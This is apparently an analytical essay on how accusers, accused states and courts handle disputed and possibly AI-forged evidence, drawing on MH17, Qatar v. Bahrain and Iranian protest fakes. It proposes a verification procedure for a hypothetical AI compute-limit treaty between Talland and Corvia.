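Russia's accusations about laboratories in Ukraine show how little an interested party can do by speaking for itself. From late 2021 Russia claimed that the United States was developing biological weapons there. An American defence agency did fund research at the laboratories, but for purposes such as biosafety and medical countermeasures. The agency answered with fact sheets and videos, which CSIS found less credible because the agency was the target of the accusation and no influential outsider had backed it up. CSIS still thinks the fact sheets were worth publishing, because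 they gave other people facts to use.

Allies can help, especially if they have their own evidence. Brookings' *The INF Treaty, Russian Compliance and the U.S. Policy Response* recommends briefing the countries within range of the Russian missiles and encouraging them to complain directly to Moscow. In late November 2018 the Dutch government said it could "independently confirm" the missile's development, according to The Moscow Times' *Dutch Ministers Accuse Russia of Developing Cruise Missile Violating INF Treaty* (2018). On 4 December NATO foreign ministers concluded that the missile violated the treaty. Two months earlier, the alliance's secretary general had said only that a violation was the most plausible assessment.

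The Dutch ministers did not describe their intelligence, so outsiders could not tell how independent it was. The Diplomat reported that the United States had shared some of its evidence with European allies. If several governments repeated one American finding, that would show they trusted it but would not add independent evidence. An ally should therefore say whether it collected its own evidence, checked the accuser's original evidence or only heard a briefing.

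The NATO allies also agreed late. President Trump had already announced on 20 October that the United States would leave the treaty. If the allies had reached the same conclusion in 2015, they could have pressed Russia together while Washington still wanted to preserve the treaty.

### How far the denials changed events

The evidence does not establish that secrecy and delay allowed Russia to win both arguments. CSIS warns that a false story can reach many people without changing any policy. Assad supporters wrote six of the ten most-retweeted posts about Douma between 10 and 16 April 2018, according to an Atlantic Council study that CSIS cites. Retweets measure circulation rather than belief, and automated accounts produced some of them. CSIS judges that the early campaign had little effect on public debate while the mainstream press was still covering the attack.

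Governments did not abandon the inspectors either. In June 2018, less than three months after the attack, OPCW members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The denials may have made opponents more determined or given hesitant governments an excuse not to support the measure, but it still passed.

The INF Treaty was also at risk for other reasons. Russia wanted the missile, and Trump also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, was building similar missiles. The Diplomat argued that Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, disliked arms control agreements and had driven the US withdrawal. Earlier disclosure might have weakened Russia's public case without saving the treaty. Russia used the lack of published proof as an argument, but nobody has shown that this argument changed any particular government's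 decision.

### Fakes that support a true accusation

An accuser's supporters can damage its case by circulating fake evidence of something that really happened. Eyal Yakoby, for example, posted an AI-generated picture of blood-soaked Tehran streets, supposedly from the January killings. *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* (Alimardani, 2026) reports that a BBC journalist exposed it within hours of its appearance on 9 April, pointing to nonsensical Persian shop signs and anatomical errors in the bodies. Yakoby deleted the post. A forensic expert examined what appears to be the same picture and found a broom that blended into a hose and lines of perspective that did not meet, according to Full Fact's *Fake image of people cleaning blood off street in Iran shared online*.

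The accused state can then truthfully call one image fake and use that to discredit the genuine evidence. Alimardani and Rigot cite no official who used Yakoby's picture this way, but other fakes provide better evidence. After an AI-generated image of bodies in a Tehran morgue spread widely, government supporters used it to cast doubt on a real photograph from the same place, according to France 24's *How AI-generated images are being used to deny the massacre of protesters* (2026). Eurovision News Spotlight had already verified videos from that morgue in *Iran crackdown* (2026).

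Alimardani reports that Iran International shared an AI-generated video of political prisoners supposedly being taken to a military base to serve as human shields. Iran's judiciary identified the fabrication and used it to dismiss reports of prisoner mistreatment in general. The outlet quietly removed the video after the judiciary had made its argument.

Accusers may be tempted to use fakes because genuine evidence is often unimpressive. Photographs that reached Alimardani from Shiraz in January showed only blood on the pavement, because the photographers could not risk raising their phones. Retouching genuine pictures is also dangerous. In April Trump shared portraits of eight Iranian women with a claim that they faced execution. The photographs were real, but somebody had apparently used AI to smooth the faces and replace the backgrounds. Only one of the women had a confirmed death sentence.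 Iran's judiciary called the post fake news, which drew attention away from the genuine cases.

An accuser should disown a fake before the accused state exposes it. Otherwise people will repeat it, and a later correction will look forced. The accuser should identify the item, explain what is wrong with it and say whether any of the accuser's own conclusions relied on it. If the accuser only deletes the item, copies will remain and nobody will learn what was wrong. This applies even when the accuser had no part in making the fake. If a private supporter of Talland posts an invented video of Corvia's computer halls and Talland stays silent, Corvia can present the video as part of the official case.

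An accuser that finds and reports its own errors also gives a judge more reason to trust its word.

### A release plan for Talland

These cases suggest an order of release that protects Talland's sources without giving Corvia an easy argument about missing proof:

1. **Fix the evidence.** Before contacting Corvia, Talland lodges hash commitments with the treaty body and two neutral governments. They cover the photograph, the message, its analysts' notes and every other image the analysts examined. Talland also orders a new satellite image in case Corvia changes the site after learning of the accusation.
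2. **Give the originals to a neutral panel.** The treaty body chooses five experts from a list that all members, including Corvia, approved when they joined. The experts read the leaked message in a secure room and take no copies.
3. **Question Corvia privately.** Talland asks whether the second hall exists, what its chips are doing and whether inspectors may visit. It gives Corvia ten days to answer. A treaty official attends and records what Talland disclosed, so Corvia cannot later say that it received no details.
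4. **Publish.** The panel reports on authenticity first, including any disagreement among its members. Talland then makes its accusation and releases everything it has already shown to Corvia, except material that could identify the leaker.
5. **Keep a public list.** The list names every item that Talland relies on and records each correction. Talland can then disown a fake by pointing out that it was never on the list and explaining what is wrong with it.

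Talland should give its confidence in each claim separately. The percentages below are invented, like the rest of the case.

| Claim | What Talland publishes | What only the panel sees | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second hall exists. | The image, the satellite's name and the exact time, so any government can order the original | Nothing | 99% |
| The site drew about 350 megawatts for 120 days. | Daily averages, with the treaty body's agreement | The full signed records | 98% |
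| A Corvian engineer wrote the message. | The passage about the training run | The full text and how it arrived | 85% |
| Both halls worked on one run above the limit. | The calculation and its assumptions | The rest of the message | 75% |

If Corvia discredits the message, the last claim becomes much weaker but the first two stand. Talland should say this from the start, so that nobody thinks one discredited item disproves the whole case. Corvia will probably quote the 75 per cent as an admission of doubt, but Talland would suffer more if it claimed certainty and then had to retract.

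The plan needs exceptions. If Corvia could identify the leaker from the questions alone, Talland should first get that person to safety or leave the message out. Talland may also have to shorten the private stage if the training run is still under way. If Talland had discovered the run on day 85, waiting ten days for an answer would have let Corvia pass the limit on day 93.

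## Testing a forgery claim before a treaty body or court

Once Talland publishes its case, Corvia can answer in one sentence that AI could have made all of it. To reply, Talland and the treaty body need image analysts, the satellite company's original data, engineers to test the meter, and several weeks. If the treaty body demands full forensic proof of every item whenever somebody mentions AI, a guilty state can delay the case for months, and the treaty body may exclude genuine evidence whose history is imperfectly documented. But if it ignores the objection until the accused state proves forgery, an innocent state that has never seen the original files cannot defend itself.

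### Dashti's three stages

Dashti proposes a middle course for the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for crimes such as genocide and war crimes. Dashti uses "synthetic doubt" to mean an objection that a digital item may be AI-generated or AI-manipulated. Reasonable doubt, by contrast, concerns whether the accused is guilty, so judges can find one video unreliable and still convict on other evidence. The proposal is untested because the court has not yet ruled on a fully argued objection of this kind.

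In the first stage, the party offering an item explains what it is, where it came from, and how it was collected and stored. An important item needs a fuller account than a background photograph does. The party must also disclose any AI processing it knows about, such as sharpening or noise removal. It does not have to run every file through a detector, and a missing content credential normally counts neither for nor against the item.

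In the second stage, the objector gives a concrete reason to doubt this item. The original might be missing, two versions might differ, or the same source might have spread fakes before. A documented alert about one face or one stretch of audio might be enough, but a screenshot of a detector's score alone is not. Satellite images often have a well-documented origin, so Dashti expects a more specific objection to them than to an anonymous video. An objector could point to another image from the same period that shows something different.

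The claim that "AI could have made this" fails the second stage because it is true of every digital file. It therefore gives the judges no reason to examine one file rather than another, and gives an expert nothing specific to look for.

If the objector gives a good enough reason, the judges choose a response in the third stage. They might ask only for a better copy and the collection records. If the doubt is more serious, they can hear experts or require supporting evidence. They can give little weight to an item that is central to the case and still seriously in doubt or, exceptionally, exclude it. Dashti also wants judges to state whether an objection affects an item's admissibility, its weight or only what the parties must disclose, so that a vague worry about technology does not become a legal conclusion.

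Dashti argues that the second stage is compatible with the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, which forbids making the accused prove innocence. The objector has to identify a problem but does not have to prove it. An objector who fails loses only the closer review and can still argue that the item deserves little weight. The prosecution must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The court already requires defendants to give notice of an alibi without requiring them to prove it. The rule would become unfair if an accused person had to hire an expert before the judges would consider the objection.

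A stronger objection is that the accused may be unable to find a specific fault because the other side holds the original. Dashti replies that judges should then accept a less detailed reason, and should consider ordering disclosure before they reject the forgery claim. This works less well if the judges can't obtain the file because an intelligence service refuses to show the original to anyone. The fairest response may then be to give the item less weight. Disclosure also takes time, and a guilty party may want the delay.

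### Claims of manipulation in the MH17 case

On 17 July 2014 a Russian-made Buk missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Dutch prosecutors charged four men from the Russian-backed separatist forces, relying heavily on recordings of intercepted telephone calls and on photographs and videos of the missile launcher. Ukraine's security service supplied the recordings, and it had an obvious interest in blaming the separatists.

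Russia's defence ministry changed its account of one video, according to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Status of the investigation and position on the progress of the trial* (2020). In July 2014 the ministry accepted the footage as accurate but said it showed a town under Ukrainian control. Investigators matched the scenery to Luhansk, which the separatists held. In September 2018 the ministry said somebody had manipulated the images. It had also published satellite photographs that, according to the prosecutors, could not have been taken on the days it claimed.

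The prosecutors considered the ministry a poor judge of authenticity, but they still sent the disputed images to the Netherlands Forensic Institute, which found no sign of manipulation. Russia then argued before the European Court of Human Rights that a YouTube copy of a different video, filmed in the town of Snizhne, carried an encoding date of 16 July, the day before the crash. The prosecutors asked for an expert examination of this claim too, because it was specific enough to test.

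They treated sweeping claims differently. Specialists had told them that nobody could usefully investigate a claim that all the calls were fake, whereas an expert could examine a strange noise or an unnatural sentence in one call. A Malaysian investigator had alleged manipulation after studying clips on YouTube. He found edits, which are to be expected in published excerpts, but he had not heard the original recordings. He also declared one call fake although a participant had publicly confirmed taking part in it.

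Only one defendant, Oleg Pulatov, sent lawyers to the trial. They agreed with the prosecution that there was no reason to doubt the calls were authentic, according to the Public Prosecution Service's *Prosecutor's reply May 16-17-18 May 2022* (2022). Pulatov instead said that the separatists had talked about a Buk to mislead the Ukrainians who were listening. The judges found this implausible, because other evidence showed that a launcher had made the journey.

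The Hague District Court's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) also addresses claims of tampering that some defendants and others had made outside the courtroom. Further examinations ordered by the court found no evidence of manipulation in the Snizhne video or a photograph from Donetsk. The judges thought it "inconceivable" that anyone could have fabricated so much evidence of different types so quickly and consistently without leaving a trace.

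The separate records were consistent with one another. Data from telephone masts matched the route that the callers discussed. A man who had photographed the missile's smoke trail from his balcony gave evidence, and experts examined his camera and memory card. Satellite images taken before and after the crash showed changes in the field the missile came from. A piece of metal recovered from a crew member's body matched the fragments in a Buk warhead.

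Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that makes the Buk, argued for a different launch site. The court gave the company's word less weight because the Russian authorities had repeatedly presented forged or apparently altered material, but it did not reject the company's findings for that reason alone. The judges would have considered a calculation that other experts could follow and repeat, but the company did not supply one.

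The Hague District Court's *Summary of the day in court* (2022) records that the judges convicted three of the men and acquitted Pulatov. They accepted his calls as authentic, but could not conclude from them that the launcher had gone on to the firing site on his instructions. A court or treaty body could likewise accept Talland's leaked message as authentic but find that it doesn't prove the alleged breach.

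The case is a limited guide to future disputes. Nobody brought rival experts to court to argue that the calls were forged. The judges' point about speed and quantity is also weaker now, since one person with current AI tools can make many matching fake calls and videos in a day. The mast data, the satellite images from before the crash and the metal in the wreckage would still be very hard to fake. The judgment also came more than eight years after the crash, while Corvia needs only 120 days to train its model.

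### Bahrain's challenge to 82 documents

In *Qatar v. Bahrain*, Bahrain called Qatar's evidence forged and had good reason to. The two countries were disputing the Hawar Islands, a coastal area called Zubarah and their sea boundary before the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that hears cases between states. In September 1996 Qatar filed written arguments supported by 81 historical documents. Bahrain said it had not known of any of them, but Qatar pointed out that two were documents Qatar had already submitted in 1992. Qatar later added a map, bringing the total to 82. Some of the letters appeared to show that Charles Belgrave, a British adviser to Bahrain's ruler in the 1930s, had fabricated evidence for Bahrain's claim to the islands.

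The State of Bahrain (1997) told the court in a letter that all 81 documents were forgeries, and gave reasons for each one. Five letters were to or from people who had died before the date on them. The supposed author of another, from 1937, was ten years old at the time, and he was still alive and denied writing it. Ottoman officials appeared to have written to each other in Arabic instead of Ottoman Turkish. Ten documents carried seals dated 10 to 30 years later than the documents themselves.

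The paper was the clearest evidence of forgery. Bahrain's experts found that several supposedly unrelated documents were on paper torn from the same sheets. One sheet was used for two letters dated 1939, one attributed to Belgrave and the other to a man who had died 17 years earlier.

Here the honest party bore most of the burden. Qatar could easily add the documents to its case, while Bahrain hired 12 experts and spent almost nine months searching 12 archives in seven countries. Bahrain also had trouble getting the originals. It asked for them in May 1997, and Qatar delivered the first batch three months later.

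Qatar at first called the letter a challenge to its good faith and said it would respond later in the proceedings. In March 1998 the court ordered it to report on the authenticity of every disputed document within six months. Qatar's *Interim Report on the Question of the Authenticity of the 82 Documents* (1998) explains that Qatar acquired them between 1989 and 1993 from 15 sellers and donors in nine countries. Qatar had asked a German forensic expert to check a sample before using them in court, and he had found nothing wrong.

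Qatar then hired more experts, who disagreed with one another. Two of them examined 75 originals and declared them all authentic. Another two examined 79 documents, including four photocopies, and found faults in 77, such as ink that was too modern and seals that did not belong. Qatar's historians argued that paper had been scarce and people had reused it, and that most of the documents fitted the known history of the region. Scarcity could explain the use of an old scrap of paper, but it hardly explains why Belgrave and a dead man would have used the same one. The historical fit does not establish authenticity either, because a competent forger would have made the contents match.

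Qatar withdrew all 82 documents in the same report, citing the conflict between the experts. It later expressed regret for the inconvenience but refused to accept the word "forged". The International Court of Justice recorded the withdrawal in *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1999) and barred both sides from relying on the documents in their next written arguments. It never ruled on whether the documents were forgeries or who had made them. The most persuasive evidence against them is the report by the two experts who found 77 faulty documents, because Qatar had hired those experts itself.

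Qatar still won part of its case after the withdrawal. In 2001 the judges awarded the Hawar Islands to Bahrain, and Zubarah and the smaller island of Janan to Qatar, according to the International Court of Justice's overview of the case. Yves Fortier, a judge whom Bahrain had appointed to the panel, objected in *Separate opinion of Judge Fortier* that the judgment merely narrated the affair when it should have commented on it. Courthouse News reports that when Qatar later faced the United Arab Emirates before the same court, a lawyer for the Emirates cited the 82 documents and accused Qatar of using false evidence again.

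Bahrain's letter is a good model for an honest forgery claim. In it, Bahrain named each document, said what was wrong with it, and gave Qatar and the court something to check. Corvia did none of this when it claimed that AI made everything.

### How a treaty dispute differs from a trial

Inspectors cannot enter a country that keeps them out. The International Court of Justice dealt with a related problem in 1949, after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. It ruled that Britain could rely more freely on indirect evidence because Albania controlled the area, although Britain still had to prove its case. In the same judgment, the court declined to draw conclusions from Britain's refusal to hand over naval orders. An AI agreement should therefore state what judges can conclude from a refusal, because they may hesitate to decide that themselves.

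The members of a treaty body also have allies, customers and enemies among the states they judge. Under the test-ban treaty, 30 of the 51 members of the executive council would have to approve an inspection on a state's territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection that one member demands of another goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. The accused state's allies could therefore block an inspection more easily under the test-ban treaty. The convention's rule has hardly been tested, because no member demanded such an inspection in its first 25 years.

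Criminal courts presume innocence because a wrongful conviction can take away a person's liberty. A treaty body sends nobody to prison, so its members can agree on a lower standard of proof. The standard can also depend on the consequence, so modest suspicion could justify a short inspection, while sanctions should require near certainty. The accuser should still carry the burden of proof, or any rival could force a state to prove that it had never hidden a training run in any of its data centres.

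### A procedure for an AI agreement

The parties should choose a **standing technical panel** before any dispute begins. Talland's neutral panel came from a list that all members had approved. Such a list could hold 30 experts, and the treaty body could draw five by lot for each case, leaving out citizens of the accuser and the accused. The panel would decide whether each item was authentic, and the member governments would decide what to do about a breach. States could abuse this system by nominating loyal officials or by refusing to approve replacements until the list ran out. The United States used the second tactic against the World Trade Organization's appeal body, which stopped hearing cases in December 2019. To keep the list from running out, experts should stay on it until their replacements are approved.

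An accused state would then have **14 days to make specific objections**. For each item it disputes, it would say what it thinks is wrong and what test could settle the question. The 14 days should start only when the panel has the original and the accused has seen as much of it as the protection of sources allows. If the accused cannot see the whole item, the panel should accept a less detailed reason, as Dashti suggests. The panel would also accept a late objection based on new information.

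Each side could use this deadline to exhaust the other. Talland might submit 100,000 files on the first day, and Corvia might answer with 500 trivial complaints. The accuser should therefore list the few items its case depends on, and the accused should rank its objections so that the panel can start with the most serious. The panel would have 30 days to report on each item, including any dissent.

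The accused state could rebut the charge by offering an inspection, which would have to begin within five days. A rival might forge evidence to get its spies into a data centre, so the treaty body should send its own inspectors and let the host cover anything irrelevant to the charge. A guilty host could abuse the offer by removing equipment before the visit. Satellite images and the power meter would help to reveal the removal, but the host could still delete many files in five days.

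The treaty should specify in advance what happens if the accused state refuses an inspection. The panel could count the refusal against the state, but only on the question the inspection would have answered. An accuser might request an inspection that no government could accept, then use the refusal as evidence. To prevent this, the panel should decide what to request and offer a less intrusive inspection before it draws any conclusion.

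Finally, a state that knowingly submits a forgery would pay for the panel's work, and for three years it would need another member to support any new accusation. A state that knowingly called genuine evidence fake would also pay for the panel's work. An accuser that withdrew a doubtful item within 14 days of seeing the objections would owe nothing, since it might have been deceived. Qatar, for example, said it had no reason to doubt the documents it bought. Without that protection, Corvia could send Talland a forged leak, wait for Talland to use it and then demand that Talland be penalized. The panel will seldom be able to prove what a government knew, which weakens the rule.

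### Corvia's case under this procedure

Talland lists its three items and gives the panel the originals. Corvia's ambassador says that AI made all three. The panel replies that it cannot test this objection and reminds Corvia of the deadline. On the twelfth day, Corvia sends a more careful answer.

| Item | Corvia's objection | What the panel does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite image | None beyond the general claim about AI | Confirms the operator's original and orders no further tests | The second hall exists. |
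| Power log | Saboteurs fed a false signal into the meter's wiring. | Tests the meter and compares the log with grid accounts and cooling records | All the records agree on about 350 megawatts. |
| Leaked message | It mentions a job title that the site does not use. | Searches older staff records and checks the message's account of a cooling failure | The site used the title until last year, and the failure happened. The message is probably authentic. |

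Corvia now accepts that the hall exists but says the hall serves finished models to users. The panel asks to count the cooling units, trace the power cables and read Corvia's internal computing logs from 20 randomly chosen hours. It can check these logs against the hashes Corvia lodged at the time. Corvia lets the inspectors see the cables and cooling units, which confirm that the hall is full of working chips. It refuses to open the logs because they contain customers' data. The panel offers to read them on site with customers' names hidden, but Corvia refuses again.

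Suppose the treaty required a probability of 85 per cent for a finding, and the panel had agreed with Talland that a single training run above the limit was 75 per cent likely. If 90 per cent of guilty states and 30 per cent of innocent ones would refuse the second request, the refusal raises the probability to 90 per cent and the panel finds a breach. If 60 per cent of innocent states would refuse, the probability rises only to 82 per cent. In that case the panel could find that Corvia had concealed a hall, but not that it had exceeded the limit.

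The finding then goes to the 30 member governments. In the earlier example, 19 of them were willing to support it, one short of the 20 votes it needed. If the treaty instead lets a finding stand unless 20 members reject it, Corvia's 11 friends and undecided neighbours cannot block it. But governments would then put more effort into controlling the panel, and powerful states might refuse to join.

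If Talland had invented the second hall, Corvia would be innocent and could end the case much sooner. Within a few days it could point out that the satellite company has no such image in its archive and invite inspectors to the empty field. Talland could still withdraw the photograph without penalty, but the next time it accused anybody, it would have to explain where the photograph came from.
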